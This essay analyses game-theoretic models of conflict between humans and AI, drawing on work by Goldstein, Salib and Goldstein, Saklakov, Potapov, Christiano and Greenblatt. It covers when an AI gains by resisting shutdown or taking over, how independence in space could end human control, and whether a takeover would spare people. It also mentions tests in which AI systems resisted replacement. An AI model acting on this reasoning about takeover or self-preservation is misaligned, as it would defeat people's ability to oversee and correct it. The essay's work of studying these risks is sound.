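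Many focal points depend on both sides having something similar to lose. One army may spare the other's cities to protect its own. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and any copy of an AI might be able to fight. Their data centers may stand inside human cities, so people might not be able to attack them without killing residents nearby. Even retaliating in kind is difficult if nothing humans do to machines corresponds to what machines do to humans.

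Fearon doubts that this kind of game explains much. Discussing surprise attacks, he writes that two countries that both prefer restraint should be able to solve the problem by talking. Powell likewise calls such failures a weak explanation for war when a better outcome is available to everyone. But talking might not be enough in Goldstein's game. A side planning total war would get 0.3 instead of 0.1 if its opponent held back, so it too would have reason to promise restraint.

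A lack of focal points could make a war more destructive, but it might also make one less likely. If both sides expect a war to destroy 60 percent of the total instead of 20 percent, the range of deals they prefer to fighting is three times as wide. This protects people only if they and the AI both foresee the danger, and even then one side might strike first out of fear.

### Whether more intelligent bargainers would do better

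Goldstein assumes that both sides act rationally, so greater intelligence alone wouldn't solve these problems. It could help if it gave the two sides new ways to prove what they know and commit to what they promise. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, suggests that an AI might delegate a negotiation to an agent whose instructions the other side can check. Two AIs in a prisoner's dilemma could then each follow the rule "cooperate only if the other is committed to this same rule." Neither could gain by betraying the other, because a program written to betray would fail the check.

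Inspection might also help when the two sides keep secrets from each other. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by Di Giovanni and Clifton, considers agents that can make what they reveal depend on what the other side has committed to. In principle, an AI could then show its military plans to a program that could use them to estimate the odds of winning but could not pass them on. Neither side would have to take the other's word or give away its advantage.

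But the power to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, that want the same resource. Each chooses a program to bargain for it, and the program can respond to what it learns about the other. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if they disagree. Before the programs meet, each AI can restrict what its own program may do, prepare further, or open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments.

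Each AI has reason to commit to a demand early, which can make a deal impossible. If Alice knows that Bob is bound to demand 70 percent, Alice may do better to take 30 percent than to fight. But if Alice has already bound itself to demand half, the demands add up to 120 percent and neither AI can back down. Alice could try to discourage Bob from committing by refusing to find out what Bob has committed to, since a commitment can't influence an AI that doesn't know about it. Bob could do the same, and both might then commit without knowing what the other has demanded.

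In this model, neither AI has secrets about its strength or willingness to fight, and every commitment is fully credible, so neither of the causes of conflict that Fearon identified is present. Conflict can still occur because each AI guesses wrong about what the other will commit to. DiGiovanni doesn't estimate how likely this is, and the model leaves out concern for reputation, which might restrain AIs that deal with many others.

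Greater intelligence might not prevent bargaining from failing. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that even extremely capable agents may start from different assumptions and so make incompatible demands. If agents can read each other's code, this problem could get worse, because aggressive commitments would be more believable. In an experiment that Qian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (2026), the agents that gained the most also made aggressive offers that others often rejected.

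A more promising idea is to make failed bargaining less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have demanded. For example, two AIs might each still demand 60 percent but agree beforehand to settle any clash by a less harmful method than fighting. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* notes that the parties can make such changes without agreeing on what is fair or altering their original demands. Macé and colleagues report a mathematical result that agents who are transparent enough to each other have selfish reasons to adopt strategies of this kind. If all of them do, each gets at least as much as it would from the trade it likes least.

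These tools suit bargaining between AIs better than bargaining between AIs and people. A human government has no source code to inspect, and its successor can break its promises. Engineers can copy every number inside a modern AI system without understanding what it will do, so they can't yet verify its promises by reading those numbers. If AIs could make reliable deals with one another but not with people, humans might also face a united group of AIs.

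In the two-period example, humans would keep the peace if they could trust the AI to leave them a little over 12 percent of the second period's total. Mohseni argues that people should set up ways to bind AI to such promises while they can still halt its development. Later, the AI would have more influence over the terms and might be clever enough to evade their enforcement.

### What Goldstein proposes, and where the model stops applying

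To reduce disagreement about who would win, Goldstein recommends better tests of military abilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AI. To slow shifts in power, he would limit how fast AI improves and restrict its ability to improve itself. The second proposal addresses the commitment problem more directly, but someone would have to enforce it, because a country that slowed its own AI could fall behind a rival that didn't.

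Other proposals would give the two sides more in common. Developers could keep civilian and military AIs clearly separate, or give AIs bodies that they could lose. Governments could publish a list that matches each human city to a computing center, so that both sides would know what they would lose if they attacked. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that a war might stay within its borders.

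Some of these ideas conflict. A territory would give AIs something to lose, but also a base from which to act together. Elsewhere Goldstein proposes making it harder for AIs to cooperate by building them in many different ways and tying each to a human country. Designing all AIs to reason like people might reduce their disagreements with humans, but would probably make it easier for them to coordinate with each other.

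Goldstein also wants AIs to be able to own property and sign contracts, because trade makes peace more valuable. In the two-period example, trade has the same effect as growth that both sides lose if they fight, but the effect lasts only as long as the AI gains from trading with people. His most ambitious proposal is to bring AIs into democratic government, on the grounds that democracies almost never fight each other. That pattern comes from countries run by humans and may not hold for voters who can copy themselves.

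These arguments apply to AI of roughly human-level power. Goldstein writes that models of strategic conflict do not apply to people who step on ant-hills, because fighting harms the stronger side less as the gap in power grows. Suppose humans had a 1 percent chance of winning and a war would destroy only a thousandth of the total. Some deals would still be better for both sides than fighting, but they would give humans only about 1.0 to 1.1 percent of the total. If the AI had to use more than a thousandth of the total to negotiate with people and monitor them, it would have no selfish reason to bargain.

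## How fear of shutdown or attack could start a conflict

Humans and an AI could have all the land and energy they want and still have a reason to fight, because either side might be able to stop the other from pursuing its goals. People might shut the AI down or train it to want something else, and the AI might kill people or take control of their affairs. A side that fears attack may decide that it is safer to attack first.

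Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes earlier writers on AI risk, including Bostrom and Omohundro, for neglecting the possibility that an AI comes to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately tries to eliminate them. They worried instead about an AI that does harm by carrying out its task in a way nobody foresaw. The criticism is a little unfair to Omohundro, who had argued that a capable AI would resist shutdown. But Totschnig adds that humanity and an AGI might each be vulnerable to the other, which could lead to all-out war. If so, trying to keep an AGI under control could provoke the disaster that control is meant to prevent. Totschnig repeats this conclusion in the journal version, *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (2025).

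### A game in which both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein model mutual fear as a game. They consider an AGI whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's. The AGI has some chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning a fight.

Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the company does better by switching it off or retraining it. The AI can't offer to pursue its own goal only in its spare time, because the company owns all its time and earnings. Courts and police would side with the company, so an AI trying to survive has reason to disable them too. Most of the danger from replacing the AI falls on people outside the company, even though the company gets the benefit.

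Each side in the game can attack or leave the other alone. Attacking means trying to put the other side out of action for good. For humans, it includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. Half measures are risky, because an AI that killed only the chief executive who wanted to shut it down would then face a much larger group of people. Salib and Goldstein give the outcomes these values:

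| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other attacks, attacking brings 1,000 instead of nothing, and if the other holds back, it brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000.

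The values reflect four assumptions: the winner of an attack can use resources the loser would have consumed, fighting destroys some resources, striking is better than waiting to defend, and a war in which both sides strike destroys the most. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't deter it, because an AI that already expects humans to destroy it has nothing more to lose.

### Why a right not to be deleted might not keep the peace

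Salib and Goldstein think a law against deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent would probably fail to prevent conflict. Humans could still make the AI work for them all the time. Under such a law, humans would choose between exploiting the AI and leaving it alone, while the AI would choose between attacking and obeying. If humans exploit it and it obeys, the law shifts 1,500 of the payoff from humans to the AI, leaving humans with 3,500.

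An exploited AI gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting an obedient AI and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they exploit it. The resulting peace depends on treating the AI badly, because if people left it alone, it would get 3,000 by staying peaceful and 5,000 by attacking.

The arrangement is also fragile. The AI will fight unless it gets more than 1,000, and humans will stop exploiting it unless they keep more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If attacking a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no version of the right could prevent war.

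The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Everything the right gives the AI comes from humans, so the more generous the right is, the more humans gain by revoking it. An AI that expects them to revoke it faces the same incentives as it would without the right. Humans' promise to uphold the right is even harder to believe if they expect the AI to grow stronger, because they then have a reason to attack while they can still win.

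### How contracts could make peace worth more than attack

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. A contract not to attack would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it if the AI destroyed humanity. But courts could enforce small, ordinary deals, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes.

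Without enforceable contracts, each of these deals is a small prisoner's dilemma. An honest exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, but cheating an honest partner gives 5. If the victim can sue, cheating gives only 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word. The AI also needs property rights, or its owner could take whatever it earned. It needs the right to sue over damage because otherwise people could destroy it at will, and their offers would amount to threats.

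Each exchange earns each side only 3, compared with the 5,000 at stake in an attack, but the sides can trade repeatedly and attack only once. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, so peace is worth more than even a successful attack, and the total keeps growing as long as trade continues.

This sum gives distant exchanges the same weight as today's. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would, in general, just increase the number of exchanges needed, but if the discounting is steep enough, no number will do. If γ is the discount factor from one exchange to the next, an endless series of exchanges at 3 each is worth 3/(1 − γ) today, which is more than 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. If γ is 0.99, the series is worth 300, and each exchange would have to bring more than 50 to keep the peace.

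How much patience 0.9994 requires depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade every day, they need to value next year at about 80 percent of this year, which many investors would find normal, but trading once a year would require extraordinary patience. Frequent, valuable trade therefore protects people much better than an occasional deal.

The game also makes peace easier to sustain by fixing an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would probably keep its earnings and could also seize the other side's. As trade makes both sides richer, each therefore has more to gain by attacking, and peace can last only if future gains from trade grow too. Those gains would disappear if humans ran out of things an AI wanted to buy.

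An AI could also spend its earnings on becoming so strong that it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight or buying weapons or political influence, and require them to disclose how they use their computing power. An AI with property has something to lose by breaking these rules, because it can be fined. The fine should depend on how much the offense helped the AI escape control, since the offense may not have caused any harm yet. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private.

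They argue that rights would at worst delay a war that would otherwise come at once. This relies on the game's prediction that war is almost certain without rights. If an AI without rights would probably have stayed peaceful, granting it rights could increase the danger by letting it grow stronger. They acknowledge that even if war was coming anyway, a delay could hurt humans, who might have beaten the earlier, weaker AI.

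### Why plenty could remove the greed but not the fear

Salib and Goldstein chose the payoffs rather than measuring them. They say the exact numbers don't matter as long as their order stays the same, and they acknowledge that a different order is possible. They use the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the best-known model of conflict without law and the hardest to escape.

In the original game, an AI has a motive to attack even without fear. If it knew for certain that humans would leave it alone, it would still gain 2,000 by attacking, because it could use resources that people would otherwise consume. Abundance might reduce that gain. An AI that already had nearly all the energy it could use would get little from taking more, and it might lose the people who repair its data centers.

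Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 2,500 to either side instead of 5,000. Peace, at 3,000, is now the best reply to peace, but attack is still the best reply to attack, because a side that holds back while the other attacks gets nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and its outcome depends on what each side expects. With these numbers, a side does better by holding back only if it is more than two-thirds sure the other will too. The two sides could destroy each other out of fear even though neither wants anything the other has.

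Both sides have to value peace for it to last. If people relied on the AI to run their power grids, attacking it might be worth only 2,500 to them. But if the AI could manage without people, attacking them might still be worth 5,000 to it. The AI would then attack no matter what humans did, so humans would do better to attack too, even though they would have preferred peace.

If war would leave both sides worse off than surrender, each would want to attack only if it expected the other to hold back. This is the game of chicken, in which a side can gain by seeming reckless.

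The rights proposal also leads to an assurance game, because a side that trades with an attacker still ends up with nothing. Trading is therefore not automatically safe even when it is worth more than 5,000 to each side. If the two sides chose only once between trade and attack, at the start, and trade would bring each a total of 5,001, a side would have to be at least 99.9 percent sure that the other would trade before doing so itself. At 6,000 it would need to be more than 50 percent sure, and at 14,000 more than 10 percent.

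This is why Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, before any AI is dangerous. Humans could exploit a weak AI without risk, so giving up that advantage to trade with it would be a believable sign that they mean to keep trading. Humans might find it hard to withdraw the rights later, but Salib and Goldstein expect people to unite quickly against AIs that had tried to seize power.

### When a takeover would pay

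Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much an AI would give up to escape the risk of shutdown. In each period, an AI under human control earns a reward r. Humans then shut it down for good with probability p. It has a probability of 1 − p of still running in the next period, (1 − p)² in the one after, and so on. With a discount factor of γ, staying under control is worth

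r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

An AI that takes over loses C and earns nothing in that period. It then earns r in every later period with no risk of shutdown, so taking over is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C. The AI does better by taking over if this is more than r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), the value of not taking over.

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, taking over is worth 99r − C and staying under control is worth about 50r. The AI would therefore give up almost 49 periods' worth of reward to eliminate a 1 percent risk in each period. Taking over makes it safer but brings no extra resources, since it earns r per period either way. If p were zero, staying under control would be worth 100r, and taking over would leave the AI slightly worse off even if C were zero.

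Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing, then at p = 0.01 an attempt with no other losses is worthwhile for the AI only if it is more than about 51 percent likely to succeed. The table gives the results for other values of p, with γ still at 0.99.

| Chance of shutdown in each period | Value of staying under control | Highest cost worth paying for a sure takeover | Chance of success that would justify a free takeover |
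|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100r | None | A takeover never pays |
| 0.1% | 91r | 8r | 92% |
| 1% | 50r | 49r | 51% |
| 5% | 17r | 82r | 17% |
| 10% | 9r | 90r | 9% |

Whether an AI gains from a takeover depends as much on how much it values future reward as on its risk of shutdown. An AI whose task ends next week, for example, has little reason to fight for long-term control. If the chance of shutdown is 1 percent in each period, even a takeover that is certain to succeed and uses up only one period of reward benefits the AI only if its discount factor is above about 0.91. At a discount factor of 0.5, the AI does better without a takeover even if the chance of shutdown is 50 percent in each period.

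The formula also assumes that waiting doesn't make a takeover easier. An AI that is still growing stronger might do best to cooperate now and attack later, so its good behavior today would be weak evidence of how it will behave in the future.

Saklakov concludes that an AI without any built-in aversion to harming people would almost always have reason to take over. The formula doesn't support such a strong claim, because it includes many cases in which the AI would lose too much from a takeover, or cares too little about the future, for one to be worthwhile. Saklakov also relies on the theorem by Turner and coauthors, which covers at least half of possible goals rather than nearly all.

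The other half of the conclusion, that an aligned AI never fights, follows because Saklakov represents alignment as a penalty for takeover large enough to outweigh any gain. This doesn't explain how anyone could build such an AI.

### How shutdown and takeover feed each other

People will probably be more likely to shut down an AI if they expect it to take over. Shutting down a useful AI means losing only its services, while they could lose everything in a takeover. For example, if the services are worth 10 and a takeover would do 1,000 worth of harm, humans do better to shut the AI down once they think a takeover is more than about 1 percent likely. They already have some grounds for suspicion, since Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which current AI systems sometimes resisted attempts to replace them or change their goals.

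Raising p can create the danger that people fear. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an AI would have to give up 20r for a takeover that is sure to succeed. If p is 0.1 percent, the AI would give up at most 8r, so it stays under control. If nervous officials raise p to 1 percent, it would give up as much as 49r, so a takeover becomes worthwhile. The threshold is a p of about 0.27 percent. Once humans see that the AI has passed it, they have even more reason to shut the AI down, which raises p again.

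In Saklakov's analysis of the human side, peace is stable only if a takeover would leave the AI worse off and both sides know it. If the AI would gain by attacking, humans have reason to strike first, and the AI, expecting that, has no reason to wait. Humans may also strike a harmless AI that they wrongly suspect. People therefore have to be able to verify that an AI is safe, which may be harder than making it safe.

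In Saklakov's model, a believable promise not to shut the AI down would remove its motive to attack, because p would be zero. In Salib and Goldstein's game, a right not to be deleted does not prevent conflict. The results differ because an AI in Saklakov's model gains only safety by attacking, while in Salib and Goldstein's game it also gains resources. Abundance would make the real situation more like Saklakov's model, in which reassurance can work. But people would still have to make the promise believable, and they would give up the power to switch off an AI that turned out to be dangerous.

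Totschnig's warning about control applies to measures that make shutdown more likely without making takeover harder. Suppose an AI has a 60 percent chance of taking over, and a successful takeover would involve no losses. When p is 0.1 percent, the AI stays under control because it would need a 92 percent chance of success. If humans start shutting systems down more readily and p rises to 1 percent, a 60 percent chance is enough for it to attempt a takeover. But if they also improve their defenses and cut its chance of success to 40 percent, it stays under control.

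The safest approach is therefore to have an effective off switch that people rarely use. Salib and Goldstein point out that even an unreliable switch would make an attack riskier for an AI. They also suggest a system that would cripple production of the most advanced chips if an AI seized power. People could get by with older chips, but the AI might lose much of what it had fought for.

### When there are more than two sides

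All these models treat humanity as one player, but a single company may be the first to decide whether to shut an AI down. If the company switches off its best AI, a rival may overtake it, so it may tolerate risks that the rest of humanity would not. A new AI may depend on the company's chips and engineers, so attacking them would harm it. Both would then have reason to avoid conflict at first. The AI's reason would weaken once it had other chips to run on and other people, or robots, to maintain them.

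Treating the AIs as one player may be more realistic. Salib and Goldstein argue that millions of copies with the same goal could act as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. AIs with different goals might instead compete, and one might move against humans early to gain an advantage over another. Saklakov suspects that a single AI with something to gain from a takeover could upset a peace that all the others preferred, but leaves the mathematics of several players to later work.

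Divisions among people could increase the risk of conflict. A faction might promise an AI rewards for helping it against its rivals, and each faction might rush to build its own AI for fear that the others would do so first. Even perfect alignment wouldn't prevent this kind of conflict, because two AIs that faithfully served mutually hostile groups would be hostile to each other.

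## Whether AI that can expand into space would leave Earth to humans

People and machines on Earth need the same land, and each can reach the other's cities or data centers. But machines may not have to stay on Earth. If they would do better in space, they might have little reason to take what people use, and people might no longer be able to shut them down.

### Why machines might do better in space

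Earth catches only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, because it is a disc with a radius of 6,400 kilometers as seen from the Sun, 150 million kilometers away. The Sun's total output is therefore about 2.2 billion times the 173,000 terawatts that reach Earth. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would take 31 years to go from using all of Earth's sunlight to using all of the Sun's output.

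The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber expects AI to go where the energy is. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* quotes him as saying in a speech that AIs would realize that most resources are in space and not in "our thin film of biosphere." According to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he predicted in 2016 that there would be trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, and that humans would not play a big role there.

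Space is also less hostile to machines than to people. In a passage that Elon University quotes, the writer Charles Platt points out that robots need no air, work well in zero gravity, and could mine the asteroid belt without any rules on pollution or safety. Platt thought this could make them a hazard. Bardi, more hopeful in *The Limits to AIs*, expects competition for land to be temporary because AIs would find better energy in space. They might then leave most of the Earth to people, with a boundary something like a treeline between the two. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) quotes Smith's proposal to speed up the development of space so that humans and AI compete less for scarce resources.

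### How a way off Earth could make a takeover less attractive

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that models of conflict often include only two choices for an AI, accepting human control or ending it by force. A third choice is to cooperate with people while building industry beyond their reach.

At first, machines in space would mine bulky materials locally and import precision parts and tools from Earth. Over time, they would make more of these parts and tools themselves. Potapov uses Mars as an example because its carbon dioxide and water ice could supply carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, and its rocks could supply metals and perhaps nuclear fuel. He thinks the project might be feasible within several decades to a century, given much better robots.

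At each stage the AI would gain independence, meaning the share of its output it could maintain without human labor, institutions or infrastructure. While its independence is low, a war would cut it off from the factories on Earth that it still needs. Once it is highly independent, people would have few ways to shut it down. The AI would have a reason to cooperate even if it didn't care about people, because cooperation is also the quickest way to escape their control.

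Potapov builds on Saklakov's model of shutdown and takeover. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, an AI would give up at most 49 times its yearly reward for a sure takeover if its yearly chance of shutdown is 1 percent, and at most 8 times if that chance is 0.1 percent.

Potapov argues only qualitatively, but he notes that one could formalize the argument by adding the AI's independence to the model. In a simple version, the AI knows in advance that its chance of being shut down will stay at 1 percent a year until its industry in space is complete, then drop to zero.

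| Years until people can no longer shut the AI down | Value of cooperating | Highest cost worth paying for a sure takeover today |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50r | 49r |
| 100 | 57r | 42r |
| 50 | 68r | 31r |
| 20 | 84r | 15r |
| Already out of reach | 100r | A takeover never pays |

The prospect of safety in 20 years removes more than two thirds of the AI's incentive to take over now, while the prospect of safety in a century removes only about a seventh. Potapov's argument is therefore much stronger if the AI can build its industry at a pace near the fast end of his range.

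Losing access to Earth's economy would also reduce what the AI earns after a takeover. If its earnings were permanently halved, taking over would leave it worse off, even if the yearly chance of shutdown were 1 percent and the takeover caused no other losses.

But independence reduces what the AI would lose by fighting, as well as its need to fight. Suppose that at first the AI would lose 60r in a takeover. With a 1 percent chance of shutdown, it would give up at most 49r to take over, so it cooperates. Years later the chance has fallen to 0.1 percent, but the AI now has its own factories and would lose only 5r in a takeover. It would give up as much as 8r, so it attacks. The most dangerous time may be the middle of the process, when the AI can manage without people but they can still hurt it.

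People might not let the process get that far. If they expected to lose their off switch in 20 years, they would have a reason to act early, like any side that expects to become weaker. Potapov acknowledges that humans may be unable to promise lasting cooperation, and that an AI may be unable to prove that it won't take advantage of them if it gets the chance. Machines far from Earth would also need looser supervision. He suggests that people keep some control by giving the AI critical supplies only if it accepts limits on what it may do at each stage, which works only while it still needs those supplies.

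If all this went well, Earth would be at peace, but people could end up with a tiny share of the solar system. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company that seized unclaimed resources in space could gain a billion times the energy that reaches Earth and come to dominate everyone else without using force. An AI could do the same.

### What orbital data centers show so far

Companies have begun to put AI computing in orbit. In November 2026, the US government authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for data centers (Digital Journal, 2026, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*). On December 1, the chipmaker Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). The platform will go into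 SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

Google already has AI chips in orbit, though engineering and financing problems remain (Lango, 2026, *Google Is Moving AI Into Orbit*). It has also ordered a rocket launch from Blue Origin for its Project Suncatcher satellites (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). Smaller companies are at an earlier stage. The start-up Orbital raised $5 million in June and plans its first test in orbit for 2027 (Tarre, 2026, *Orbital raises USD $5 million for AI compute satellites*).

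SpaceX's full million satellites could carry 175 gigawatts of computing (Heffernan, 2026, *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*). Running all year, they would use about 1,500 terawatt-hours, more than one and a half times what the International Energy Agency expects all data centers to use in 2030, but still less than 1 percent of the energy people use today. SpaceX has permission for the satellites but has not yet built them, and experts disagree about whether the idea is an opportunity or hype (Wainscott-Sargent, 2026, *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?*).

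The plans do support Smith's idea that scarcity on Earth can push computing into space. In parts of Britain and North America, a new data center can wait 5 to 15 years for power, according to Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026). A satellite makes its own electricity and needs no cooling water from a town in a drought. Orbital data centers would still need chips, so they would not ease the memory shortage.

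In Potapov's terms, these projects are at the very start of the first stage. People make the chips, launch the rockets and issue the licenses, and if launches stopped, nobody could replace the satellites that failed. The projects also show only what companies choose, not what an AI with its own goals would. The companies are still building data centers on Earth as they expand into space.

### Why an AI might use Earth anyway

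An AI could expand into space and still use Earth. Nate Soares, a colleague of Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that it could take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things. If the AI is indifferent to people, it will take the energy in living things as long as this yields more energy than it uses up.

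Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI with no interest in people would have no reason to let sunlight reach Earth. He imagines AIs surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy they collect by 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, which he could easily afford to give a stranger, but that doesn't mean he will.

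Leaving Earth its sunlight could mean giving up more of the Sun's light than Yudkowsky estimates, because he treats the Sun as a point. The Sun is a wide disc, so a single layer of collectors at Mercury's distance would need a gap large enough for light from the whole disc to reach Earth. About 1 part in 75,000 of the Sun's light would escape through that gap, equivalent to about $2 million of Arnault's money. A second layer farther out could catch most of the light that missed Earth. The loss would still be small, so Yudkowsky's point would not change.

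Soares expects Earth to freeze behind such a swarm. That depends on the swarm's design, because the collectors would have to release the energy they used as infrared heat, some of which could warm the planet. But plants can't grow on infrared light, so crops would fail either way.

Earth's resources are also the nearest, so an AI might use them first. In the *Transcript* of a follow-up interview with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky says an AI could start colonizing the universe slightly earlier if it consumed all the easily accessible energy on Earth's surface before leaving. Galaxies keep moving out of reach as the universe expands, so an AI that started earlier could reach more of them.

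An AI would gain little energy by burning Earth's living things. Soares recalls that burning everything alive on a square meter of land yields about ten times the energy of one day's sunlight there, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure in years. On that estimate, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as ten days of the planet's sunlight.

The side effects of rapid industrial growth are a more serious danger. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on Soares's essay, thinks a ruined climate is a more important and more plausible danger than a swarm around the Sun. An AI that builds its first rockets and factories on Earth could overheat the planet long before it has a use for most of the Sun's energy.

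Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Distance wouldn't remove this threat, so an AI that had already left Earth might still have reason to stop people from trying again. A commenter replied that the AI would have enough resources to assign several AI guards to every human being, an arrangement that would keep people alive but under permanent control.

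### How little it would cost to spare people

Yudkowsky grants in the Bankless interview that an AI would need to care about people only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them. People also don't need all of Earth's sunlight to survive, since human bodies run on only about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. The disagreement is over whether an AI would care even that much.

Christiano estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. He argues that when the gain is this small, even a slight preference for or against people matters more than the resources. Humanity willingly spends more than a trillionth of its income (about $100 a year) on many things, including protecting nature and honoring gods that most of the people paying don't believe in. He knows of no convincing model of AI psychology that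 rules out similarly slight concern for the civilization that built the AI.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping people alive would mainly delay an AI, because it would have to build more slowly or more carefully. It would probably lose less than a month, and with it less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It would give up less by moving people into shelters while it wrecked the surface than by preserving Earth.

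That estimate assumes an extraordinarily patient AI. An AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.99 is patient by human standards, but it would lose about 0.08 percent of everything it hopes to gain if it were delayed by a month. That loss is more than 800,000 times Greenblatt's billionth, so the AI would spare people only if nearly a thousandth of its concern were for them. Greenblatt gives only about a 30 percent chance that an AI would care more than that. He recognizes that impatience could defeat his argument, but adds that an impatient AI would also gain less from a takeover and be more willing to make deals.

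Competition among AIs could also make them unwilling to spare people if doing so slows them down. A delay of a few days hardly matters if one AI controls everything, but an AI racing rivals for the same asteroids could lose much of its share. Christiano considers war between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover. In *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*, he adds that his estimate of the danger includes AIs that care a little about people but fail to coordinate. Plentiful resources in space don't prevent this, because each AI would be fighting for a larger share of them.

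An AI that did not care about people might still spare them if killing them was more trouble than it was worth. Matthew Barnett compares such an AI to the United States, which could easily occupy Costa Rica but has little to gain by doing so. With so much material available in space, the AI could lose more to even modest resistance than it would gain from human land and bodies. People would be protected only while they could resist, and a superintelligence might have weapons that gave them no chance to.

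The AI might also spare humans to gain something from others who care about them. Greenblatt suggests that it could one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. A commenter on Soares's essay raises the related issue of reputation, since an AI can't be sure how other powerful beings would respond if it destroyed its makers. Soares doesn't rule out that humans might survive on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but considers this a poor substitute for the future they could otherwise have had.

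Greenblatt roughly estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be an 85 percent chance that they had at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 70 percent chance that they had one strong enough to protect people from industrial expansion. He expects a takeover to kill about half of all people on average and gives a 25 percent chance of human extinction. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 of those 25 percentage points, and the rest comes from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want people dead. Christiano similarly estimates about a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill billions.

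These are personal judgments, and people who accept the same reasoning can disagree widely. One reader told Greenblatt that the chance of an AI caring even a little was no more than 10 to 15 percent, and attributed most of that chance to trade with aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares also think even slight concern is unlikely, according to *Resources for Chapter 5*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argues that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He also warns that an AI with a faint interest in something like humans might replace humans with a version it liked better.

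## What terms a much stronger AI would offer

An AI that spared people would still have to decide how much land, energy and income to leave them. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a completely selfish superintelligence would often gain by leaving people enough to keep working. Mohseni argues that people could live in peace with a much stronger AI and still be worse off than before AI existed. Both can be right, because Thompson compares people's situation with losing everything, not with their situation before AI.

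### Why a selfish AI might tax people instead of robbing them

Thompson imagines an AI that needs zinc to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. People own the zinc, and at first they can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its computing power. Whether the AI buys the zinc or steals it depends on how much punishing the AI would hurt people. Suppose a theft would do people 10 units of harm. If punishing the AI would do them only 4, they will punish it, so it buys the zinc. If punishing it would do them 15, perhaps because their hospitals rely on the same AI, they do better to put up with the theft, so it steals.

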